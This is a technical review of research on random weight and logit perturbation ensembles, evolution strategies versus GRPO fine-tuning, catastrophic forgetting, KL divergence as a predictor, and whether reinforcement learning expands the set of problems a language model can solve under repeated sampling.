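Each ensemble member has its own fixed set of numbers, which it adds to the token logits at every step of every answer. Adding 0.7 to a token's logit about doubles its probability relative to tokens whose logits stay the same, so one member might use "so" instead of "therefore" slightly more often in all its answers. Selection and voting work as in RandOpt.

With 1,000 members to choose from, logit perturbation, which leaves the model's weights frozen, raised Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3% on MATH-500. Weight perturbation reached 74.7% with 1,000 members and 80.7% with 5,000. Dufour and colleagues also ran both methods with 5,000 members under Gan and Isola's original settings. They found no statistically clear difference in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Logit perturbation was better in three and worse in three. It is therefore fairer to call the methods equal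 than to call logit perturbation better.

The same rerun included a plain majority vote over 50 samples from the untouched model at a temperature of 0.7. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model and benchmark | Greedy | Weight perturbation | Logit perturbation | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
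| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 81.0 | 87.9 | 87.6 | 88.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Countdown | 12.5 | 33.2 | 40.4 | 24.9 |

The MATH-500 scores are lower here because the original settings cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, half the length that Dufour and colleagues otherwise allowed.

On GSM8K, voting with the untouched Qwen model accounts for the whole gain, including whatever part of it came from newly correct answers. Olmo's result on Countdown is more striking. Its majority-voting baseline is 25 points higher than the 66.8% Gan and Isola reported, which removes most of the reason to look for experts in weight space. The weaker Qwen model's own samples are too unreliable for voting to help much, and choosing members by their scores on the 200 questions adds a good deal.

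### What the reply refutes

Dufour and colleagues show that an ensemble can improve this much without any experts nearby in weight space, so the improvement is not evidence that such experts exist.

The selected copies' weight changes also look much like random ones. Among the 50 best copies of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown, the average cosine between pairs of weight changes was 0.00006, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. If the copies shared the same improvement, their changes should point in similar directions. Averaging the weights of selected copies into one model gave a score of 68.4%, barely above the greedy score of 66.6%, as one would expect if the changes were unrelated and mostly cancelled out.

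Dufour and colleagues also offer a reason why the two kinds of perturbation behave alike. A small change σε to the weights shifts the logits by approximately σJ(x)ε, where J(x) contains the derivative of each logit with respect to each weight. The perturbed model therefore behaves roughly like the original with an added logit shift that depends on the text so far. At σ = 0.001, this approximation correctly predicted 89.7% of the cases in which a perturbation changed the most probable next token.

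The approximation gets worse quickly as the perturbations grow, predicting 47.2% of the changes at σ = 0.004 and 25.3% at σ = 0.006. Gan and Isola measured solution density at 0.005, so the explanation hardly applies to those measurements. Their finding that more perturbations raise the score in larger models still stands. Dufour and colleagues tested language models only up to 7 billion parameters and say larger ones may show effects that logit perturbation misses.

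Two methods can also reach the same score in different ways. To test for this, Dufour and colleagues applied weight and logit perturbations together. In nine of twelve model-task pairs, this did no better than the better method alone. That fits a shared mechanism, but it would also happen if each method alone were already close to the best score voting can reach.

### Predicting the commonest class

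The chemistry benchmark in these experiments, USPTO, shows how a search can raise accuracy while making a model worse at telling classes apart. The model reads a chemical reaction from a US patent and writes the number of one of ten classes. The classes differ in size, so always answering with the most common one scores 31.9%.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracies within each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Suppose a test has 60 reactions in class 1, 30 in class 2 and 10 in class 3.

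| Classifier | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good on all classes | 30 of 60 | 15 of 30 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Leans towards class 1 | 48 of 60 | 9 of 30 | 1 of 10 | 58% | 40% |
| Always answers class 1 | 60 of 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 60% | 33% |

Moving down the table, accuracy rises as the classifier pays less attention to the reaction.

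Dufour and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared their two methods on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Logit perturbation had higher accuracy than weight perturbation (42.7% against 39.4%) but lower balanced accuracy (26.7% against 29.7%). It gained its lead by predicting the most common class more often. Both methods were more accurate than the original model (28.6%) and than always giving the same answer (31.9%), so the ensembles still distinguished some reactions. The lead reversed under the original settings, with 5,000 members in each ensemble, where weight perturbation scored 42.6% and logit perturbation 39.8%.

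The smaller Qwen models collapse more completely onto a single answer. Under those settings, the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 6.3% to 31.9% and the 3-billion-parameter model from 7.0% to 31.9%, whichever method made the copies. Giving the most common class for every reaction also scores exactly 31.9%. In an earlier run with 1,000 weight-perturbed copies, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's ensemble already gave that class for 76% of the reactions. It scored 24.9%, roughly four times the original score but still lower than the constant answer.

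Selection can easily find this shortcut. If the 200 selection questions have the same mix of classes as the test, about 64 of them belong to the most common class. Any copy that writes that class number more often will gain on those questions, and a weak model will lose little on the others because it answered few of them correctly. Voting then removes many of the remaining answers that give a different class. A plain majority vote without selection scored only 2.5% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

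A test with equal numbers of reactions in each class would expose the problem, because an ensemble that always gave the same answer would score 10%. New questions drawn from the same patents would not expose it, because the most common class would be just as common among them. These ensembles gave the same answer to different questions, which is also a more severe loss of variety than a fall in output diversity.

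A fixed correction to the class scores can sometimes be useful. Dufour and colleagues adjusted an image classifier by adding log(true frequency / predicted frequency) to each class's score, with both frequencies measured on a validation set. On Waterbirds, a test with two classes of bird, this raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by 5.0 points. Logit perturbation gained the same amount, and weight perturbation gained only 0.3 points. On USPTO, by contrast, the search favoured the class that was already the most common.

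### Why the ensemble needs variety

RandOpt is consistent with the idea that narrowing raises scores, even though it depends on having many different copies of the model. The copies may disagree, but the ensemble gives only their most common answer to each prompt.

On a sample of Countdown questions, selected copies of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct were each right about 70% of the time, while the most common answer among 50 copies was right on about 91% of the full test. Voting helps when wrong answers are more scattered than right ones, and identical copies would gain nothing from it. If the correct answer is 24 and four of ten copies give it, 24 wins the vote as long as the other six all give different numbers.

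For members drawn without selection, Dufour and colleagues prove that a vote of K members returns the most frequent answer with a probability of at least

1 − (A − 1) × exp(−Kγ²/2)

where A is the number of possible answers and γ is the most frequent answer's lead in probability over the next. With two possible answers, a lead of 0.4 and 50 members, the probability is at least 98%. The formula applies equally when the most frequent answer is wrong, and then adding members only makes the error more certain.

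Selection can change which answer is most frequent only if the members stay the same from one question to the next. A member that always gives certain tokens higher probability can do well on the 200 selection questions and keep that bias on the test. Ordinary temperature sampling draws new random numbers for each answer, so choosing the best of 5,000 samples by their scores on old questions would have no effect on new ones.

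Persistent preferences can also make a vote worse. Dufour and colleagues give an example in which the correct answer is AB, and the model slightly prefers A as the first token and B as the second. With new random numbers at each step, AB is the most common result, at 36%. With a fixed bias, a member that strongly favours one token chooses it both times. AB falls to 20%, while AA and BB each reach 40%, so the vote gives the wrong answer.

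*Modular Norm RandOpt* (2026), a version of the method that adapts the perturbations to the network's architecture, gives a way to separate the quality of the members from the effect of the vote. Let p(m) be the share of questions that exactly m members answer correctly, and q(m) the share of those questions on which the vote is right. The ensemble's accuracy is the sum of p(m) × q(m) over all m. The difference in accuracy between two ensembles therefore has two parts. One comes from p, when more members are right on questions where that affects the vote, and the other comes from q, when the vote is right more often with the same number of correct members.

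On GSM8K, the modified search chose ten ensemble members from 25 candidates, while ordinary RandOpt chose ten from 300. The modified search scored higher with all three random seeds, and each time most of its advantage came from p, the support for correct answers among its members. The comparison does not measure how much either method gained over voting with the untouched model.

### Selected copies on new questions

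Voting can raise an ensemble's score even when the individual copies have barely improved. On Countdown, the best copy of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct that Dufour and colleagues found gained 11 points on the selection questions but only 2.4 on new ones, as expected from selection bias. On 200 held-out questions, selected copies averaged 69.7%, randomly chosen copies 69.4% and the original model 67.7%. For this model, selected copies were almost no better than random ones, and most of the ensemble's gain came from voting.

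Gröger, Wen and Brbić (*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, 2026) tested individual copies across a wider range of models. For each of 18 language models, they made 300 random perturbations at several scales, kept the 20 with the highest scores on a selection set and tested those on separate questions. On GSM8K, at least one selected copy still beat the original for 12 of the models. On average, four of the 20 selected copies did so. Most of the apparent experts lost their advantage on the new questions, and some of the others may have kept theirs by luck.

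A single copy that reliably kept a large lead would be better evidence for experts in weight space than any vote. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) searches for such a copy, using the results of earlier trials to choose the next, so it needs fewer trials than blind guessing. Dufour and colleagues consider this work compatible with their own because a guided search of the weights may be useful even if RandOpt's gains do not depend on where the copies lie in weight space.

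Gröger and colleagues have their own explanation of why random search sometimes succeeds. They trained a "shift adapter", which adds one fixed vector to the model's internal state after each layer, whatever the question. On 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy across the 18 models from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that can change the model's processing differently for each input, reached 74.5%. They conclude that the original model already had the abilities these tasks need and that training mostly pushes it into a state where it uses them. On this view, a random perturbation sometimes gives a similar push by chance.

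They tested this explanation on nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or returning only the last word of the input. They measured how far they could stretch or rotate the trained push for each behaviour before it lost half its effect. If success is a matter of chance, behaviours that tolerate larger errors should be easier to find. Random search found no experts in the least tolerant quarter of model and behaviour pairs, but found them in 17% of pairs in the most tolerant quarter. This pattern supports their explanation, though even in the most tolerant quarter experts were far too sparse to form a thicket.

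## Training on one task and testing on others

RandOpt makes one round of random changes to copies of a model's weights and then selects among the copies. Evolution strategies (ES) try random changes over hundreds of rounds and update the model itself after each one. The finished model therefore uses new weights for every task, including tasks that were not scored during training. Several groups have tracked both a trained task and an untrained one to see whether gains on the first come with losses on the second.

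### How ES updates the weights

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied evolution strategies (ES) to all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters.

1. Make N perturbed copies of the model (30 in their experiments) by adding fresh random noise σε to its weights, as RandOpt does.
2. Let every copy answer the training questions by greedy decoding. Convert its reward R to a standardised score Z by subtracting the copies' average reward and dividing by their standard deviation.
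3. Move the original weights by the average of the noise, weighted by the scores:

θ' = θ + α × (1/N) Σ Z_i ε_i

Here α sets the size of the step. The step moves the model towards the noise of copies with above-average rewards and away from the noise of the others. On average, it points in the direction that most increases the reward of the model's close neighbours.

GRPO standardises rewards in a similar way, but it compares several answers from one model. It then uses backpropagation to compute how each weight affects the probability of each token in those answers. ES saves memory by skipping this calculation, but it does not directly measure which weights mattered. Even a weight that has no influence on the reward therefore usually changes at every iteration. The weighted average of its 30 noise values typically has a size of about 1/√30, or 0.18, so the weight shifts by about 0.18α in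 a random direction each time.

Qiu and colleagues trained seven models on Countdown, and ES beat GRPO on all of them. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose from 0.7% to 37.3% with ES, while the better of two GRPO set-ups reached 14.8%. Dufour and colleagues measured 12.5% for the same model before training, so the 0.7% starting score is oddly low. Differences in prompts, graders or length limits probably explain the discrepancy, so part of the gain may come from fixing the format of the model's answers.

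### Forgetting in a small model

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), using the same ES method and a different implementation of GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 200 Countdown examples with an ES population of 30. ES reached 53.0% and GRPO 56.4%, so ES no longer had its large lead. Across two models and four tasks, GRPO scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. The margin was usually 3 or 4 points, but 22 points for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Countdown.

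Abdi and colleagues also tested each checkpoint of the Qwen Countdown run on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible ending to a short passage. The ES model had made nearly all of its Countdown gain by about 200 iterations, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that, to about 10% below its best value. The GRPO model's HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

The researchers looked for the cause in the weights. They measured how far each model had moved from its starting point using the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. After 500 iterations, the ES model had moved about a thousand times as far as the GRPO model. GRPO's update was also sparse, with close to 95% of the weights changing by less than one millionth, while ES changed far more of the weights.

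Both differences occur alongside the forgetting, but the two methods differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that either one caused it. The evidence for forgetting also comes from only one 1.5-billion-parameter model, one training task and one test of earlier ability. Abdi and colleagues acknowledge that a single test cannot detect every kind of loss.

Sparsity is a doubtful explanation for another reason. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, traced the sparsity of reinforcement learning updates to bfloat16, a number format that stores each weight with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.0001 apart, so a change of 0.00001 is lost in rounding. When the researchers trained with a more precise format, the models performed the same but the updates were no longer sparse. GRPO may therefore leave weights unchanged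 because its steps are small and the rounding is coarse, not because it singles out the relevant weights.

### Equal scores, distant weights

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, repeated the test with a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They trained it on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), one after the other, with 200 examples of each. In separate runs on single tasks, ES with 300 iterations scored higher than GRPO on all four. In sequence, however, 300 iterations per task clearly damaged the earlier tasks, so the researchers cut the number to 100. After each stage they tested general knowledge with MMLU and instruction following with IFEval, with these results in per cent:

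| Stage | MMLU, ES | MMLU, GRPO | IFEval, ES | IFEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.5 | 77.5 | 79.7 | 79.7 |
| After Countdown | 77.0 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| After mathematics | 76.2 | 77.5 | 82.6 | 80.6 |
| After chemistry | 74.6 | 78.0 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| After BoolQ | 73.8 | 78.3 | 81.9 | 78.4 |

Forgetting also occurred on MMLU, though it was milder than on HellaSwag and built up slowly. ES did better than GRPO on IFEval, but that test has only about 540 prompts, so differences of a point or two could be noise.

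The model also lost some of what it had learned through ES. Averaged over three runs, Countdown accuracy fell from 75% after the mathematics stage to 65% at the end of the sequence, with large differences between runs. Under GRPO it stayed at about 70%. In a single run with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Countdown accuracy reached 37% with ES training and fell back to 20% after the later tasks, while the GRPO model stayed at 40%. Hoy and colleagues call ES with 100 iterations "comparatively stable", which seems too favorable a description of the Countdown results.

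After the Countdown stage, the ES model was 87 times further from its starting point than the GRPO model. Hoy and colleagues explain the distance as a random walk through weights that hardly affect the reward. If all d weights were irrelevant, the expected squared distance after T iterations would be

α² × T × d / N

With α = 0.00075, T = 100, N = 30 and about 4 billion weights, the formula gives a distance of 87, and the measured distance was 87.3. After all four tasks, or 400 iterations, the formula gives 173, and the measured distance was 173.0. The formula doesn't depend on what the model learned, so a run with meaningless rewards would have moved the weights about as far.

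The random walk also explains how two models with equal scores can have weights that are far apart. Suppose the score depends on one weight, x, but not on another, y. GRPO moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), while ES ends up at (1, 80). Both points, and every point on the line between them, get the same score. Hoy and colleagues tested such a line by mixing the weights of their ES and GRPO models in proportions of 25%, 50% and 75%. Accuracy on the trained tasks did not collapse for any mixture, and some mixtures beat both original models.

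Weight changes that don't affect Countdown scores may still affect MMLU scores. When Hoy and colleagues moved a model's weights progressively further in the direction of its ES update, its MMLU and IFEval scores fell about as they did in a random direction. The scores fell faster over the same distance in the direction of the GRPO update. GRPO may preserve other abilities because it moves the weights only a short distance, while ES moves them so far that even a slow decline adds up.

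### Large updates without forgetting

In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) answered Abdi and colleagues. They trained three models on GSM8K and a fourth on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems. ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, but the three GSM8K models' average accuracy on five other tasks changed by only +0.1, +1.5 and −0.5 points.

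They also reset the smaller weight changes to zero. This undid most of the changes with little effect on the trained task, as one would expect if much of the movement were a random walk. A large total distance moved by the weights is therefore not enough to predict broad forgetting. Ba and colleagues attribute the earlier result to overfitting on a small training set.

Their reply does not settle the matter. The models had less to learn, since ES raised GSM8K accuracy by only 3 to 4 points in two of them and lowered it slightly in the third, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Models that gained so little are a weak test of whether learning causes forgetting. Overfitting also doesn't fully explain Abdi and colleagues' results, in which Countdown accuracy levelled off while HellaSwag accuracy fell. The amount of training is a simpler explanation. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, ES and GRPO had both lost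 half a point on MMLU after the first 100 iterations, and the gap between them appeared later.

### KL divergence as a predictor

A change in the model's answers might be a better guide to forgetting than distance in weight space. Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. GRPO improved performance on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere, even without a KL penalty. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only by losing earlier abilities, most sharply after training on mathematics.

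The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task and averaged over the original model's answers. A curve fitted to this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image network, where researchers could measure everything precisely, the divergence explained 96%, compared with 34% to 58% for three measures of weight change.

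The image network also provided a test of causation. Its task was to classify a handwritten digit as even or odd by outputting any digit of the same parity. Suppose the network is given a 4 and assigns probability 0.6 to "4", 0.09 to "8", 0.01 to "0" and 0.3 to odd digits. It can become perfectly accurate by dropping the odd digits and keeping the even ones in proportion, which is a KL divergence of log(1/0.7), or 0.36, from its starting distribution. It can also become perfectly accurate by always answering "0", but that requires a much larger change, with a divergence of log(1/0.01), or 4.6.

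Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on arbitrary labels may move a model far from its original answers. Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives, so it tends to find a solution closer to them. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a network on labels calculated to be as close as possible to its original answers, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, so the choice of target answers mattered more than the training algorithm.

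The proof that reinforcement learning finds the nearest solution holds for an idealised model. It concerns KL divergence averaged over the trained model's answers, which was a slightly weaker predictor (93% in the image network). Real training is biased towards common answers, so it can drop correct answers that the nearest solution would keep.

### On-policy data as the rival explanation

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, give more weight to where the training answers come from. Data are on-policy if the current model wrote them. Reinforcement learning produces such data all the time, while SFT usually relies on outside answers. The researchers trained on one task and averaged the change in accuracy over the others, which included mathematics and two safety tests. These are their results for Countdown, in percentage points:

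| Model | Training | Countdown | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | SFT | +25.5 | −36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | REINFORCE | +7.5 | +0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GRPO | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SFT | +10.4 | −29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | REINFORCE | +11.9 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO | +29.2 | +0.3 |

REINFORCE is an older algorithm that trains a model on its own answers without comparing them within a group. Models trained with REINFORCE improved much less on the training task than those trained with GRPO, but lost just as little performance on other tasks, so the group comparison cannot explain why GRPO preserves that performance. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following.

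Chen and colleagues' intuition for this result is that SFT makes outside answers more likely, and the added probability can come from any of the model's other answers. In a simulation with one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task, SFT eroded the old peak, while on-policy training, which uses the model's own samples, moved only the new one. When a single peak covered both, on-policy training caused slightly more forgetting than SFT. The simulation is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that a forward KL penalty preserves variety, because their penalty keeps the model close to its own earlier answers, not to outside ones.

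The two explanations overlap, since Shenfeld and colleagues agree that on-policy data keep KL divergence small. They differ on whether KL divergence fully explains forgetting, and Chen and colleagues found that the two were not always linked in their experiments. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on correct answers that the original model had written. Under Shenfeld and colleagues' theory, this should cause little forgetting, because such answers follow the always-correct distribution closest to the original model, but the models forgot a great deal. Perhaps repeated training on a fixed sample pushes a model well past the distribution the sample came from. Having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most or all of the forgetting.

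Other evidence suggests that the model doesn't have to generate its own training data. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh model on the outputs of one already trained with reinforcement learning, and the fresh model matched the first one's balance of learning and forgetting.

ES complicates the KL explanation. Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers, using a reward based only on length. At almost the same reward, the model trained with ES had a KL divergence of 0.27 from the original, compared with 1.38 for the model trained with GRPO. With a weak KL penalty or none, models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to write short strings of nonsense, but those trained with ES never did. The researchers took the low divergence as a sign that ES preserves earlier abilities.

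Hoy and colleagues also found that after training on Countdown, ES had a lower KL divergence on that task than GRPO (0.21 against 0.38). But ES had changed the model's answers to chemistry and BoolQ questions more, with divergences of about 0.13 on each, compared with 0.04 and 0.05 for GRPO. Measuring KL divergence only on Countdown would have missed this part of ES's drift.

Reinforcement learning does not always keep a model close to the original. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), models trained on unfamiliar tasks drifted further from their original language with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) than with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Models of the same type that started from different random seeds also became less legible to one another. The experiments measured the language of the outputs, not the loss of other abilities, but they suggest that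 how close RLVR keeps a model to the original depends on whether the model can already find good answers.

### When narrow training helps other tasks

Training on a narrow task can also improve performance on other tasks. When Hoy and colleagues trained a model with ES on Countdown and then mathematics, its chemistry accuracy rose from 64% to 69%, averaged over three runs, before it had trained on any chemistry examples. Training on Countdown alone raised mathematics accuracy by almost 4 points. GRPO produced little such transfer.

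In Ba and colleagues' experiments, training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO on DeepScaleR's mathematics problems raised its score from 62.9% to 66.6% on MBPP, a test of basic programming, and from 24.2% to 31.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Its score on Countdown, which is closer to the training material, fell by about a point. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing scores 25% and the model started at about chance. The GPQA gain may therefore come from better reasoning about science, or from learning to finish an answer and state a choice.

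The same uncertainty applies to the chemistry gain, because 200 arithmetic puzzles cannot teach a model chemistry but can teach it to follow an answer format, which could raise its score. A gain from following the format would be useful transfer, but it would not mean that the model reasons better.

Mathematics training did the most harm in Shenfeld and colleagues' SFT experiments but helped science and programming in Ba and colleagues' GRPO run. The training method seems to matter more than the subject. *CapTrack* (2026), a study of several model families and training methods, likewise found that forgetting was not inherently linked to the subject of the training data. It measured particularly strong changes in robustness and default habits, which tests of factual knowledge can miss.

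### Forgetting and diversity collapse

Forgetting is a loss of ability on other tasks, while diversity collapse is a loss of variety in the answers to one prompt. Either can happen without the other. If a model used to name the capital of Peru correctly and now guesses among five cities, it has forgotten something, but its answers have become more varied. A model can also lose variety and still be able to solve a problem, as when it starts giving the same correct proof every time.

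Ba and colleagues measured both narrowing and forgetting. As they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, the entropy of its answers to GPQA questions fell substantially under GRPO but changed little under ES. Yet GRPO raised the model's average accuracy on the five untrained tasks by 0.7 points, so by these measures it narrowed the model's answers without making it forget. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) also reports that ES led to higher entropy than reinforcement learning, and to fewer questions that the base model could solve in many tries but the trained model could not. This second measure counts losses on particular questions rather than testing an unrelated ability.

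Abdi et al., Hoy et al., Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. measured forgetting but not output diversity. A stable HellaSwag or MMLU score after GRPO doesn't show whether the model's answers have become less varied. Neither does KL divergence, because it rises whether the answers become more varied or less.

### Ways to reduce forgetting

Many methods for reducing forgetting work partly by limiting how much the model learns. In *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026), a stronger KL penalty preserved general abilities but reduced the gain on the new task, and a weaker one did the reverse. A method that restricted the direction of the updates improved both. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) cites work by Biderman and colleagues showing that models trained with LoRA, which limits fine-tuning to a small set of directions, forget less only to the extent that they learn less.

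*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) measures this trade-off for a model learning new facts. Accuracy on facts the model already knew peaked at about 93% and ended at 83% under elastic weight consolidation, a method that penalises changes to weights important for earlier tasks. A stronger penalty kept that accuracy at 87%, but the share of new facts the model learned fell from 95% to 44%.

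Changing the training data may work better than limiting changes to the weights. Besides writing new answers for each pass, a developer can mix general text back into the data. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that this significantly reduced the loss of performance on general text.

For ES, the simplest remedy is to stop training once performance on the new task stops improving, which happened after about 200 iterations for Abdi and colleagues' model. Stopping earlier can leave the score lower than it could have been. Hoy and colleagues' model scored 68.1% on chemistry after 100 iterations and 76.5% after 300. Another option is to use more copies per iteration. By their formula, using 120 copies instead of 30 would halve the random drift over the same number of iterations, but it would need four times as many model evaluations.

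## Sampling a trained model many times: what reinforcement learning adds and removes

Reinforcement learning may cause a model to lose the ability to find unusual solutions to the kind of problem it was trained on, even if it has forgotten nothing. To measure this, researchers sample the model hundreds of times on each problem, before and after reinforcement learning, and compare its coverage, which is the share of problems it solves at least once.

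### Curves that cross

Much of the dispute over this question starts from a comparison by Yue and colleagues. In their mathematics experiments, they took Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and compared each pretrained model with a version trained with GRPO on the GSM8K and MATH training sets, rewarded only for correctness. Both versions got the same prompt, without worked examples, and the same temperature of 0.6. They drew 128 samples per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on two small sets of competition problems.

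With one sample per problem, the trained models solved more problems than the base models. The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of samples and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative problems from mathematics and science, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart with 128 samples per problem. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

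The curves were similar for programming and visual mathematics, although the starting models there had already been instruction-tuned. Yue and colleagues list which problems each model solved in one part of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

The crossing is less regular than the headline result suggests. In a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad mathematics, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500. These are the results for GRPO, in per cent:

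| Training | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain in pass@1. Coverage barely changed over those steps, and on MATH500 it rose by a point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 on Omni-MATH rose by 3.2 points while pass@256 fell by 4.4. Yue and colleagues also tried five other algorithms. Three matched or slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on Omni-MATH, and all five did so on MATH500. In this experiment, the loss of coverage therefore depended more on the length of training than on the use of reinforcement learning itself.

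A higher sampling temperature did not bring back the lost solutions. On AMC 2023, another competition set, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature from 0.6 to 0.9 to match the entropy of the base model's outputs. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Raising the temperature makes every unlikely token more probable, including the wrong ones, so it can restore variety without restoring the particular solutions that training had suppressed.

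### Checking for lucky guesses

If the base model's successes after many samples were lucky guesses, the crossing would be weak evidence about reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems each model solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, each model had 25 such problems. The base model gave at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25, and the trained model to 23 of its 25.

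AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so some can be guessed. The researchers removed problems that the base model sometimes answered correctly without showing reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. Among the hardest of these, the base model solved seven and the trained model six. Sound reasoning supported five of the base model's seven successes and four of the trained model's six. One other base model solution was too abbreviated to judge.

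These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole pattern, but they are too small to establish the base model's advantage on AIME, because the difference after checking is only one or two problems. The programming results are stronger evidence because lucky guesses are rare in programming.

### Does reinforcement learning add capability?

Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning of RLVR models "remains bounded" by that of their base models. Besides the lists of solved problems, they support this with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model:

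perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token t | earlier tokens))

Here T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1, and higher values mean that it gave the tokens lower probabilities. Under the base model, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the base model's own more typical solutions. This test used only two AIME problems with 16 answers each. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so one unlikely but decisive idea would barely change it in a solution of a thousand tokens.

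Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, gave a different result. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored well above the base model at every k. Pass@k at large k can therefore reflect new abilities.

Even so, the measure changes much more when a model loses a rare solution than when it learns to produce that solution reliably. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@256 of 92% on that problem. Training that raises its success rate to 90% adds only 8 points to pass@256, while training that lowers the rate to zero removes all 92. A trained model can therefore become far more reliable on many problems and still score lower because it has lost a few rare solutions.

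A model that succeeds at a task only very rarely may also not count as able to do it. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and a model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task with probability 0.5^20, or about once in a million tries, so its pass@256 is about 0.02%. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but that is enough to make a practically impossible task feasible.

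Whether the untrained model could "already" do this task depends on the sampling budget. With a million samples, it would have about a 61% chance of succeeding at least once. If someone could check each step before the model began the next, it would need only about 40 attempts at individual steps. Yue and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, that even random tokens would eventually spell out a proof given enough samples, but they argue that their budgets of up to 1,024 samples are realistic. Within those budgets, reinforcement learning should have an advantage on long tasks with many dependent steps, but short competition problems test this poorly.

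### Evidence for newly solvable problems

Longer training on a wider range of tasks has produced some of the strongest counter-evidence. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao, Lu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They kept a KL penalty but periodically updated its reference model to a more recent version of the model being trained. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed in every sampled attempt. The gains in coverage tended to be largest where the starting model was weakest. Some of these gains may come from learning the answer format rather than from new reasoning, since a model can fail an unfamiliar puzzle every time because it does not know what form the answer should take.

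Chen and colleagues looked for problems that a model could solve only after ordinary RLVR. They took Qwen2.5-Math-7B from the 20-pass training run described earlier and tested it on 976 problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench. The base model solved 711 of these at least once in 256 samples and failed on the other 265. After two passes of training, the model solved 70 of those 265.

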